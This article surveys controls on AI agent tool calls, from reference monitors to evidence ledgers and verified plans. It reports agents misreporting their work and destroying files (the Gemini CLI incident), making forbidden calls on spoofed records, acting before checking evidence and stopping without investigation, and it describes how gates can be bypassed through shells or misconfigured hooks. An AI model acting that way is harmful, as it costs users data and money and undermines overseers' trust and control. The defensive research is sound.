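# Refusing AI agent actions that rest on bad reasoning, and governing agents whose tools are only partly visible

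## How AI agents act and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting another action. According to *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a proposal for controlling such systems, agents in production already issue refunds, change cloud infrastructure, manage credentials and approve spending.

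An AI agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone reviews them, so engineers have begun to add checks that run after a model requests an action and before the action is executed. Many of these checks test whether the agent is permitted to take the action at all. A growing number of systems also examine the grounds for the action and refuse it when those grounds are missing, contradictory, out of order or about the wrong object. Grounds with any of these defects count as malformed reasoning, even if the action turns out well.

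### One refund, step by step

A customer asks an online shop to refund one of two $60 charges on her card statement because she believes both are for order 4417. The shop handles such requests with an agent that has three tools: `list_charges`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`.

The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, a definition of each tool and the customer's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. Here the sensible request is a call to `list_charges` for the customer's account.

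No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only a structured request, made up of a tool name and arguments, that other software has to act on. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result (two charges, A and B, $60 each) to the prompt, and queries the model again. This time the model outputs a call to `issue_refund` with charge B and the amount 60. The harness passes the call to the payment provider, the money moves, and a confirmation is added to the prompt. A third call sends the customer a note. The model then outputs plain text with no tool call, and the loop ends.

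GitHub's *Agent loop* describes the harness of the Copilot command-line agent as "purely mechanical". The harness executes the tools the model requested, then calls the model again. The model's output determines which tools run, with what arguments, and when the loop stops. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. Most people would not want to approve that many calls individually.

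The refund and the message are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the conversation. The lookup only reads data, so the agent can repeat it without harm. An article by a developer of trading agents, published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, describes a payment call that times out with no acknowledgement. Someone then has to choose between retrying, which might pay twice, and dropping the transaction. An agent correcting a double charge can refund the customer twice in the same way.

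### How an agent learns of a tool

The model's prompt contains a short definition of `issue_refund` but not the code behind it. When the tool belongs to someone else's server, that definition often arrives through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools on separate servers. The current specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes two requests. The server answers a `tools/list` request with its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. A `tools/call` request names one tool and supplies the arguments. The first version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2024), already had the same three fields for each tool.

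For the shop, the definition might give the tool's name as `issue_refund`, its description as "refunds a charge to the customer's card", and its required inputs as a charge identifier and an amount. Software can use the schema to reject a refund with no amount, but not to tell whether the refund is for the right charge. The schema also does not control what the server does once the call arrives. The description is whatever the server's developer wrote. Developers can add annotations about a tool's behaviour, but under the specification, clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. The list of tools may also change, and names need only be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`.

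### Four places to stop the refund

Suppose the record of charge B shows order number 4471. The customer bought two things at the same price, their order numbers look alike, and the agent is about to refund a correct charge.

The model itself might stop the action by generating a question for the customer about the other order instead of a tool call.

If the system makes the model write out its steps in advance, the next place to stop an action is the plan. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes an agent in which the model draws up a graph of tool calls, and separate software schedules and runs them. Coding agents offer a milder version, such as the plan mode documented in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, in which the model explores and proposes changes while file edits wait for approval. A reviewer of the refund plan could notice that no step compares the order numbers of the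 two charges, but not that the numbers differ, because the lookup has not run yet.

An action gate comes later, after the agent proposes a tool call but before the call runs, and works with the actual arguments, in this case charge B and $60. Anthropic's toolkit lets developers attach hooks, small programs that can intercept, modify or block a call before it runs. A hook on `issue_refund` could fetch the record of charge B and compare its order number with the one in the customer's complaint.

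The last place to stop an action is inside the tool. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs and control access, and it has a standard way to report a broken business rule as an error, which the model can then use to correct the call. The payment provider's ledger may show that someone has already refunded charge B, which perhaps no other part of the system records. But the ledger doesn't contain the customer's message, so the provider can't tell that she meant a different order. For some tools, these checks are also the only stop that software imposes. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and leaves tools from MCP servers to enforce their own guardrails.

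### A trained refusal and a refusal in software

A refusal by the model and a refusal by a gate may look the same to the customer. The model's refusal is output that training has made more or less likely, and that likelihood can shift with the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and the model version. A gate's refusal comes from code outside the model that blocks the call.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested both models' own refusals and an external check. It placed a spoofed record in the context of four models to give them a reason to make a forbidden call, while the software that executes tools accepted high-risk calls only with a valid signed token. Over 316 to 450 trials per condition, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the call 99.4% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. The external check rejected every unauthorised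 attempt, but the paper acknowledges that this result holds by construction, so the more informative finding is the spread between models. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better, but an operator who relies on trained refusal still has to measure it again after every change of model. The token check also interfered little with legitimate work. Among the three models that attempted the forbidden call, between 97.5% and 98.2% of authorised deletions went through.

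Instructions in the prompt have the same weakness as training. Guerin and Guerin observe that a model can ignore "do not call destructive tools" because of a hallucination, an overfull context or an attacker's text. They cite a 2025 evaluation by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence broke all twelve model-level defences tested. Fatmi argues that better alignment, prompting and reasoning all operate before execution, so none of them can enforce a refusal once a request has reached a system that acts on it.

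The advantage of using software to stop actions depends on the kind of software. A second article from O'Reilly, on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads), says the check must be ordinary deterministic code, because a second language model can fall for the same tricks as the first. According to *Tether* (2026), however, many production harnesses use a second model to review commands before they run. This reviewer can block a call whatever the first model produced, but its own verdict is also probabilistic. Deterministic code, however, refuses only what someone wrote a rule for, while a trained model may refuse in a case that nobody foresaw. The O'Reilly article concedes part of this. For pure judgements, such as whether an email is phishing, it leaves the model in place and limits the damage with reversible actions and human review.

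### The reference monitor

The idea of a gate that every request must pass is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel the US Air Force convened because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that some malicious user would write programs to seize control of the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

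Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could change it. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it works in all cases. In the panel's view, break-in exercises are no substitute for this analysis, because a system's security remains unknown even when a team of hired attackers fails to break in.

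A Honeywell machine of the time showed how the requirements depend on one another. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have made the monitor far too large to verify, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. The rule applies fairly easily to agents, since a tool that can pay out money without passing the gate needs as much scrutiny as the gate.

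In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation, which means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They extended it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A gate that has approved one refund should therefore still check the next one.

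*Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a gate that runs as a separate process and forms the only connection between the agent and an MCP server. It has four layers of deterministic rules, any of which can deny a call. The gate achieves complete mediation, meaning that it checks every call, only if the deployment leaves no other path to the tools. Fatmi adds a check at the point of execution. The component that executes actions requires a signed approval for that exact action, which a call that bypasses the gate would lack. In Fatmi's own single-machine benchmark, none of 10,000 direct calls got through. The same benchmark reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by Fatmi's definition means that about seven in 10,000 attempts executed without valid approval. Fatmi attributes these cases to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but does not reconcile them with the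 result for direct calls.

### Allow, block, defer, and what happens when the check breaks

A gate can allow a call, block it, or defer it until more evidence or a person's decision arrives. Fatmi's design has these three outcomes, named PERMIT, DENY and DEFER. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for such systems, has five. It adds MODIFY, which lets the action proceed with changed arguments, and splits deferral into STEP_UP, which waits for a person's approval, and DEFER, which suspends the action because the context is insufficient, ambiguous or conflicting. In the refund example, a shop could use STEP_UP to have a manager approve large amounts, and DEFER when a complaint does not identify the charge. In *Trident* (2026), a design that draws up rules for each task in advance, a call that no task rule covers goes to the user unless it violates a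 more basic policy.

If the check crashes, times out or loses its connection, a default applies. A fail-closed gate refuses the action when it breaks or cannot decide, and a fail-open gate allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for refusing by default, which is that people quickly notice when a system wrongly denies them something but may not notice when it wrongly allows something. The drawback is that the shop can't refund anyone while a fail-closed gate is broken.

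Current software does not always follow the advice. Hooks in Anthropic's coding agent can send each proposed call to a web service that decides whether to allow it. If the service fails, a setting determines whether the action goes ahead, and the default for this type of hook is "continue". A shop that checked refunds this way and kept the default would pay out unchecked refunds while the service was down. Fatmi's prototype does the opposite. In a test with timeouts and a kill switch, it denied or deferred all 200 requests.

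### Two questions

A reference monitor of the 1972 kind would let the mistaken refund through, because the agent has permission to issue refunds, charge B exists, and $60 is below any likely limit. Fatmi explicitly leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope. There is some reason to think software can recognise a permitted action that rests on bad grounds. The O'Reilly article on prompt injection recommends that the gate compare an amount with the balance in the company's own records, regardless of the figure given in an email. Comparing order numbers would be the same kind of test. But somebody has to think of the comparison beforehand, and the gate needs access to the facts.

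The second question is how much such recognition helps if some actions never reach the check, or reach it in a form it cannot interpret. *Kairos* (2026) objects that a gate on tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares, and proposes monitoring files and network traffic instead. A configuration mistake can also let declared calls through unchecked. In Anthropic's hooks, for example, a pattern that gives a server's name without the wildcard after it matches none of that server's tools, so the hook never runs. *Agenra* (2026) has formally verified rules but must still assume that tools have only the effects their developers declared. Shell commands are even harder to check because, according to *Tether*, existing monitors expect structured calls with a known meaning and an explicit target. If the shop's agent also has a shell and the payment provider's password, it can issue the refund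 from a script without calling `issue_refund`, so the check on that tool never runs.

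## What counts as malformed reasoning behind an action

Software can refuse an action for having bad grounds only if someone has defined bad grounds in a way it can test. The grounds for an action are the facts the agent has when it acts, from the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Besides the defects named earlier, outdated grounds also make the reasoning malformed.

### Five defects in one refund

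Take again the customer who disputes one of two $60 charges, A and B, because she believes both are for order 4417.

Invalid form is the easiest defect to find. For example, an agent might request a refund without a charge identifier, or cite evidence from a lookup that never ran. Software can catch either mistake without any knowledge of refunds.

Evidence is missing if the agent refunds charge B without opening the charge's record. The refund request is complete and may be right, but nothing the agent has seen shows that B is a duplicate.

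An agent can also do the research and still have evidence about the wrong object. For example, it opens the record of charge A, finds that A is eligible for a refund, and refunds charge B. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same case, in which reading an amount of $49.99 from one charge does not establish the amount of another, even if the two amounts match. The error can come at the last step. In one of the paper's test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol gathered all the evidence required to submit a bibliography, then submitted an identifier different from the one in the task records.

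The fourth defect is steps that contradict each other or come in the wrong order. For example, an agent refunds charge B as a duplicate even though the charge record gives order 4471 and the complaint gives 4417. Or it tells the customer that her money is on its way before the payment provider has confirmed anything. Order matters most when one action depends on the result of another. If the message to the customer has to quote the identifier that the refund returns, R42, the agent must wait for it and not substitute one from another refund.

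The last kind of malformed reasoning relies on stale evidence. For example, the agent reads the record of charge B in the morning, an employee refunds the charge at noon, and the agent refunds it again in the afternoon.

Software needs only the tool's schema and a log of the agent's calls to check for invalid form. To find the other four defects, it also needs a record of what the agent read, when the agent read it, and which object it was about.

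### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The account comes from Gupta's own GitHub post, which is no longer online, and a transcript of the session. *Remediation*, by the software engineer Jack Vanlightly, retells the steps from the transcript. Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if the command had worked and issued a move command for each file. It then listed the original folder, found it empty, and reported that this stage was complete.

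An Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* explains that Windows renames a file when told to move it to a folder that doesn't exist. Each file therefore took the missing folder's name and overwrote the file before it. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, all but one of the files were lost.

Two of the defects appear here. The agent never confirmed that the new folder existed, though every move depended on it. For its final check, it looked at the source folder instead of the destination, and an empty source folder doesn't show that the files arrived. Listing the destination before the first move would have exposed the problem while the files were still intact. No permission rule would have helped, because Gupta had asked the agent to move the files.

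### False beliefs, forbidden actions and bad outcomes

Malformed reasoning is easy to confuse with a false belief or a bad outcome. Suppose the payment provider's database wrongly lists charge B under order 4417. An agent that reads this record and refunds the charge is acting on a false belief, but the record gives it good grounds for that belief, so a check on its grounds will let the refund through. A well-supported refund can also turn out badly, for example if it goes to a card that the customer has since cancelled.

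The definition is harder to accept when the action was right. Suppose charge B really is a duplicate and the agent refunds it without checking. The customer gets the correct amount, but the refund is still an unsupported action, meaning that the agent took it before establishing the facts it depended on. The same agent would have refunded charge B just as readily if it had belonged to order 4471, and a score based on results would reveal the habit only after it had cost the shop money. Avoiding the error also takes little work in this case, because the agent only has to look up one record before paying.

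Suppose the agent checks everything, correctly finds a duplicate, and refunds $60, although the shop requires a manager's approval above $50. The reasoning is sound, but the action is forbidden. A useful test is whether more evidence would help. Another lookup can supply missing evidence, but it can't make an unapproved refund permissible. The distinction is less clear when the rule depends on a fact. If manager approval is one of the facts the agent must establish, paying without it is both forbidden and unsupported. Lin and colleagues let authorization be one of the required facts, so their kind of check can enforce some rules, provided someone has listed them.

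He, Wang and Zhang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*. Their monitor scores an agent's run separately on role (whether the agent stays within the scope it was given), goal (whether it is still pursuing the user's objective) and evidence (whether its actions rest on what it has observed). An agent can fail on one and pass the others. For example, it may have evidence for everything it does and still exceed its role. They tested the monitor on runs in which an attacker used only ordinary system tools. The best single-step measure reached an AUC of 73.5%, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The three scores together reached 97.5% to 98.9%, and dropping any one of them made the result worse. This is fair evidence that the three faults are distinct. It doesn't show that a gate could do as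 well during a run, because a language model assigned the scores after the runs had ended.

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups malformed reasoning with other faults. It trains a critic model that accepts an action only if it finds no hallucination (an unsupported assumption or invented argument), no violation of the domain's rules and no wrong choice of tool. Only hallucination is clearly a defect of grounds. The critic judges each action on the information available at that step, which fits the definition here. Its training labels don't entirely fit, because the system that produces them may also see the correct sequence of actions. Saeidi and colleagues allow this because the agent's own view is often not enough to settle the label. The extra information probably makes the critic better, but the critic may also learn to reject some actions that the agent had no way of knowing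 were wrong, which are errors but not malformed reasoning.

### The Evidence Ledger

Lin and colleagues turned the idea of supported action into SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in six areas, from customer service and infrastructure to healthcare and smart homes. For each consequential action *a*, the designers wrote down a set of requirements R(a), the facts that an agent must establish before taking it. These can include the target, its current state, the amount, the authorization or the version of a document. The central condition is then

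Supported(a) ⇔ for every r in R(a), r is established before a.

A fact counts as "established" only if the task description or an earlier tool result provides valid evidence of it, about the right object, at the time of the action. A fact that is true in the simulated world is not established if the agent never observed it.

To apply the condition, SafeActBench keeps an Evidence Ledger, which links each fact to the tool call that produced it and to the object and state it describes. Deterministic code replays the agent's run against the ledger. It also checks that the agent used the right tool, target and arguments, and that later actions used the results that earlier actions actually returned. The code doesn't read the model's reasoning, and no language model acts as judge. The agent sees neither the requirements nor the expected actions.

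Lin and colleagues ran the benchmark's five protocols on ten configurations. They tested each of five models (Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) in two harnesses, a coding harness associated with the model's family and a common harness built with the evaluation framework Inspect AI. Every configuration attempted every case three times. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best overall score.

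| Protocol | Cases | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | Range across ten configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decision | 86 | Correctly choosing allow, block or defer for a given action | 97.7% | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Completing the required investigation and then not acting | 63.4% | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | 131 | Establishing all the evidence, then taking exactly one correct action | 60.3% | 31.3–61.1% |
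| Chain of actions | 132 | Evidence before each action, with later actions using earlier results | 60.6% | 12.1–65.2% |
| Branching workflow | 132 | The same, in any order the dependencies allow | 65.9% | 34.1–65.9% |
| All | 656 | | 67.2% | 37.7–67.2% |

These scores can be trusted only as far as the requirements are right. Two annotators examined 120 cases, at first without seeing the designers' requirements. Before a third person settled disagreements, they agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary and 87% of the time on whether the agent's observations had established it. In a separate audit of 300 actions from real runs, reviewers overturned five of the evaluator's verdicts. The code therefore applies its rules accurately, though the rules themselves are a little more open to dispute. The annotators all belonged to the research team.

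### Judging an action and carrying one out

The drop from 97.7% to 60.3% seems to show that models recognise a well-grounded action much better than they perform one. The gap was wider for GLM-5.2 in its own harness, ZCode, which tied for the best score on fixed decisions but had the worst overall score, 37.7%.

Some of that difference could come from the cases, since the fixed decisions and the single actions are separate sets. Lin and colleagues therefore gave three configurations the same 100 single-action cases in two forms. When the agent received the complete evidence and a proposed action, it judged the action correctly in 95% to 99% of cases. When it had to find the evidence and act itself, it succeeded in 28% to 52%. All the proposed actions were valid, so a model that always approved would have scored 100%. However, all three configurations rejected each of 24 invalid actions in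 a side test.

A further control used equal numbers of cases where the right decision was to allow, to block and to defer. It gave the agent a proposed action in both forms and scored only the decision. The gap shrank from 43 points to 11 for DeepSeek in the Inspect harness, and from 66 to 13 for GLM in ZCode. For GLM in Inspect it reversed, partly because many of its answers in the static form were invalid. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code made the right decision in 94.9% of these cases when it had to retrieve the evidence itself, and in 100% when the evidence was supplied.

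A large part of the original gap therefore arises when the agent must construct the action itself and the evaluator also requires complete evidence. The control changed both conditions at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It suggests, however, that agents often reach the right answer without establishing everything it depends on, like the agent that correctly refunds charge B without checking.

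The benchmark's scoring is also strict by design. A single-action case requires between six and seven lookups on average, and an agent that misses one fails the case. An agent that made each of six independent lookups 92% of the time would make all six only about 61% of the time. A score of 60% could therefore come from an agent that investigates fairly thoroughly but skips something in four runs out of ten. That may be tolerable for a refund, but when an action can't be reversed, the skipped lookup may be the one that mattered.

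### Where the grounds give way

Most single-action failures happened before the action. Among runs in which the agent tried to act, between 37% and 67% tried before the required investigation was complete. Once it was complete, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time in both harnesses. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's failures in Claude Code were premature actions. This is encouraging for building action gates, because a gate that detects missing evidence would address the most common fault, and the agent can usually complete the task once it has the evidence.

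Workflows with several actions fail in more ways. In the chains, between 12% and 80% of runs reached an action with a requirement unmet. Between 12% and 33% carried out at least one action and then failed to complete the workflow properly, which in a real shop could mean an unrecorded refund. In one branching case, Claude Opus 5 correctly submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task. The simulator then rejected its attempt to close the filing because the agent had not read the required record of the legal rule.

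Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases, using DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their own harnesses. The agents acted less often, but still did so in about half of the cases (46.5% to 53.5%). In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted, it had queried the tool that should have supplied the missing record, though that doesn't prove that it requested that exact record or noticed the gap before acting. In the 22 cases that allowed it, Lin and colleagues instead changed a field so that it violated a condition for the action, and the share of runs with an action fell by 55 to 70 percentage points. Removing a record reduced the share by 37 to 45 points, but over a different set of cases. On identical cases in the Inspect harness, DeepSeek and GLM acted about equally often under either change.

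Lin and colleagues then tried to make the gap more noticeable. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect, but a false reassurance made the agents act less often. When the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, DeepSeek went from acting in 23 of 43 cases to 6, GLM from 20 to 10, and Qwen from 23 to 6. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the evidence than to absence alone. The result covers three models and one wording, and does not include Claude or GPT. Still, it is a reason not to rely on an agent to notice what it hasn't seen. Software that compares a list of requirements with a ledger can find missing entries as easily as incorrect ones.

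### Investigated non-action

If acting too early were the only error, an agent could get a perfect score by never acting. SafeActBench prevents this with 175 cases of what Lin and colleagues call investigated non-action, in which the agent must complete the investigation that shows why it should not act, and then stop.

In the refund example, one agent declines because it "cannot confirm the duplicate", without having opened the record of charge B. Another opens the record, finds order 4471, and declines for that reason. Only the second agent has a reason to give the customer, and only it would have paid the refund if the charge had been a duplicate. An agent should gather missing evidence while it still can, and refuse only if a necessary condition turns out to be violated or still can't be settled.

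Depending on the configuration, between 22% and 63% of runs on these cases stopped too soon, with neither an action nor the required investigation. Changing the harness can shift the same model from one error to the other. In ZCode, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of single-action runs and failed to act in 1%. In the Inspect harness, it acted too early in only 29% but failed to act in 37%, so its total failure rate was nearly the same. Counting only unsupported actions would make the Inspect version look much safer, but would miss failures such as not issuing a legitimate refund.

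An agent can score low on investigated non-action without doing anything dangerous, and Lin and colleagues warn against reading the score as a rate of unsafe actions. In one case about a backdated subscription refund, Claude Opus 5 made both required lookups and issued no refund. Proof of cancellation was unavailable, and the agent failed because it reported "block" instead of the expected "defer". The difference matters because a deferred request stays open until the proof turns up, but this error is much less serious than paying a refund without evidence.

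### Grounds that no ledger records

Skilled people often act well for reasons they could not list. A clerk who has handled thousands of disputes may see two equal charges a second apart and know at once what happened. A model may have absorbed similar knowledge in training, but its action would appear unsupported in a ledger that records only the task description and tool results. If so, some of the failures in SafeActBench are competent shortcuts.

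Contrary to this objection, the ledger doesn't prescribe one path. In tests, it accepted equivalent facts from different tools, several observations that together established a fact, and indirect confirmation of a change. An early version wrongly rejected four valid alternatives because it mishandled dates, but Lin and colleagues fixed the fault before the final runs. The corrected version still rejected all 20 examples with evidence about the wrong object and all 30 with stale evidence.

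The remaining case is knowledge that exists only in the model, where the objection is stronger for some facts than for others. A model can't learn from training whether a charge made yesterday has already been refunded, so the agent has to check the state of a particular record. But the model may well know a general rule, such as when a company may close a compliance filing. The agent that skipped the legal record might have been right about the law or might have been relying on an outdated version of it, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

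The main reply to the objection is that someone other than the agent can check only observable support. He and colleagues similarly restrict their monitor to the task and the visible actions and results, partly so that it works with any agent. However, the existence of support does not prove that the agent relied on it. An agent can open the record of charge B, ignore it, and refund the charge for an unrelated reason, and the ledger will still show a supported action. Lin and colleagues explicitly accept this limit. Whether a model's written reasoning could reveal what it relied on is a separate question.

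One could also require the agent to record its unstated grounds. In a supplementary study, Lin and colleagues had agents list the questions that could change their decision, choose lookups to answer them, and cite the results before submitting an action. Excluding the fixed decisions, Qwen's success rate in its own harness rose by 11.6 points, but Claude's in Claude Code fell by 9.1. GPT-5.6 in Codex improved from 52.7% to 74.0% on single actions but dropped from 64.4% to 32.6% on branching workflows, where more runs also failed to finish. In a variant, software gathered much of the evidence for the multi-action cases. This raised the overall score of all ten configurations, by 16.2 points for GLM in ZCode but by no more than one point for any version of Claude, GPT or Qwen.

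## Checking a whole plan before any tool is called

Lin and colleagues' Evidence Ledger finds a premature action only when it replays a finished run. If an agent must first write out its plan, software can detect a missing lookup before the agent acts, as long as the plan is in a form the software can check.

Language models usually write plans in prose, so one way to check a plan is to translate it into a formal model. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 do this. A model checker, which searches a model's possible states for violations, then tested whether each plan reached its goal. This method told valid plans from invalid ones 95.9% of the time, excluding the 7% of cases where the output was unusable. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully matching the plan's intent. GPT-5 did better, at 99.6%, when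 it judged the prose directly. But in *VerAct*, Nguyen found that having language models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mostly because they confused the timing of events or got the arithmetic wrong.

Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, avoids the translation by having the model write its plan in a small formal language from the start (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026, *SOTERIA*). A program checks the plan against the organisation's rules, and the same plan then guides the agent's work.

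### A cancellation plan

A Soteria plan is a guarded transition system, which is much like a flowchart. Its states are the stages of a procedure, and its transitions lead from one stage to the next. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A guard is a condition that must be true before the agent can follow a transition. An agent can't know in advance what a lookup will return, but guards let it write down what to do in each case.

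Each tool also has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a guaranteed postcondition on its result. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number.

The main example in the Soteria paper is an airline passenger who asks to cancel reservation RES123. The model produces this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
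|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `Get-Resv` fetches the reservation | `CHECK_AGE` |
| `CHECK_AGE` | `Hours-Diff` computes `hrs`, the hours since booking | `CHECK_RULES` |
| `CHECK_RULES` | None | `DO_CANCEL` if `hrs` ≤ 24, otherwise `NOT_PERMITTED` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | `Cancel-Resv` cancels the reservation | `DONE` |
| `DONE` | End: task completed | |
| `NOT_PERMITTED` | End: agent cannot safely continue | |

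The plan fetches the right reservation and applies the airline's 24-hour rule to reject late requests. But the airline also forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it, and no step checks for that. Someone could book a round trip in the morning, fly out at noon and cancel the whole reservation in the evening.

### The rule in symbols

Soteria stores the airline's rule as a specification, a formula about the sequence of tool calls:

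∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

In words, every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c′* to the tool `No-Flown` that returned true for the same reservation. The symbol ≺ means "happened before", and *rid* is the reservation's identifier. `No-Flown` returns true if the passenger has not flown any of the flights.

This formula is close to Lin and colleagues' condition for a supported action. It rules out missing evidence, evidence about the wrong reservation, and a check made after the cancellation. It still allows stale evidence, because an earlier check counts no matter how long ago the agent made it.

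Specifications can also restrict where a value comes from. In another of the paper's examples, a refund amount must depend on the output of an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a figure.

### Three tests

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, an automated verifier, which tries to prove three properties without calling any of the agent's tools. The proofs use a formula Σ(*s*), which describes every combination of values that the plan's variables could have when the plan reaches state *s*. Soteria builds it by following the plan from its first state, adding a tool's postcondition after each tool call and a guard's condition after each guard. At `DO_CANCEL`, for example, Σ includes `hrs` ≤ 24. If several paths lead to the same state, Σ covers all of them.

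Contract satisfaction means that the plan never calls a tool with invalid inputs. For every call to a tool with precondition P and arguments *v*, at state *s* and behind guard *g*, Dafny must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

The precondition must therefore hold in every state that could arise when the plan reaches the call. Suppose a plan subtracts a fee from a fare and pays out the rest, using a tool that requires a positive amount. The plan fails this test unless a guard or an earlier postcondition ensures that the fare is greater than the fee.

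The second property, progress, means that the plan has no dead ends. Every state must be reachable in at least one case, and at a state with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard must be true in every possible case:

Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The cancellation plan passes at `CHECK_RULES`, because `hrs` is always either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would get stuck there, and Soteria would reject the plan.

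Dead ends also occur in workflows that developers design by hand. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email agent whose developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The paper's checker finds the dead end from the graph alone and prints the path that leads to it, whereas a runtime check would miss it until a normal-priority email arrived. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that 15 verify plans before execution. Most of those 15 need a finite workflow specified beforehand. In Soteria, by contrast, the model can write a new plan for each request.

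The third test is policy compliance, which requires every path through the plan to satisfy every specification. For each path, the verifier keeps a hypothetical log that records the order, arguments and results of the tool calls, and which results each variable depends on. It then checks the log against the specifications at every end state.

The faulty plan has two paths. The path that ends at `NOT_PERMITTED` contains no cancellation, so it automatically satisfies the rule about flown flights. The path that ends at `DONE` calls `Cancel-Resv` once but never calls `No-Flown`, which the rule requires first. Dafny reports the failed condition, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has looked up RES123.

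The corrected plan needs a new state, after the lookup, that calls `No-Flown` and lets the agent continue towards the cancellation only if the result is true. The specification requires a true result, so a plan that called `No-Flown` but cancelled regardless of the result would also fail.

### Repairing a rejected plan

When a plan fails, Soteria sends the model feedback on which specification the plan broke and how to fix that type of mistake, and the model tries again. The model had eight retries in the main evaluation.

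Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A new plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier relies on the sub-plan's contract without checking its steps again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight retries, and 48.5% passed at the first attempt. Without the library, 38 of 60 passed, 23.3% at the first attempt. The failures that remained with the library were also easier to fix, since they were mostly syntax errors, whereas the model working without it kept breaking specifications in ways that required a redesign.

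If no version passes every test, Soteria goes ahead with the strongest partly verified plan and adds warnings about the unproved specifications to the agent's prompt. On its own, this fallback would make the plan check fail-open, so Soteria has a second check during execution.

Another option is to have a separate program write the plan. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use the language model to turn a request into goals, and a classical planner, which is a search program, then assembles the tool calls. The plans track which inputs are available but not the values of those inputs. In tests with three models on four benchmarks, the method beat a standard tool-calling agent by up to 28.9 percentage points. The planner builds the plan from the tool catalogue, but the language model can still misunderstand what the user wants.

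### Carrying out the plan

A verified plan doesn't prevent violations by itself, because the model carrying it out may depart from it. Soteria shows this model the plan as a worklist, a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If `Hours-Diff` returns 26, the cancellation branch disappears and only the refusal remains. The worklist only guides the model, which can still propose any tool call.

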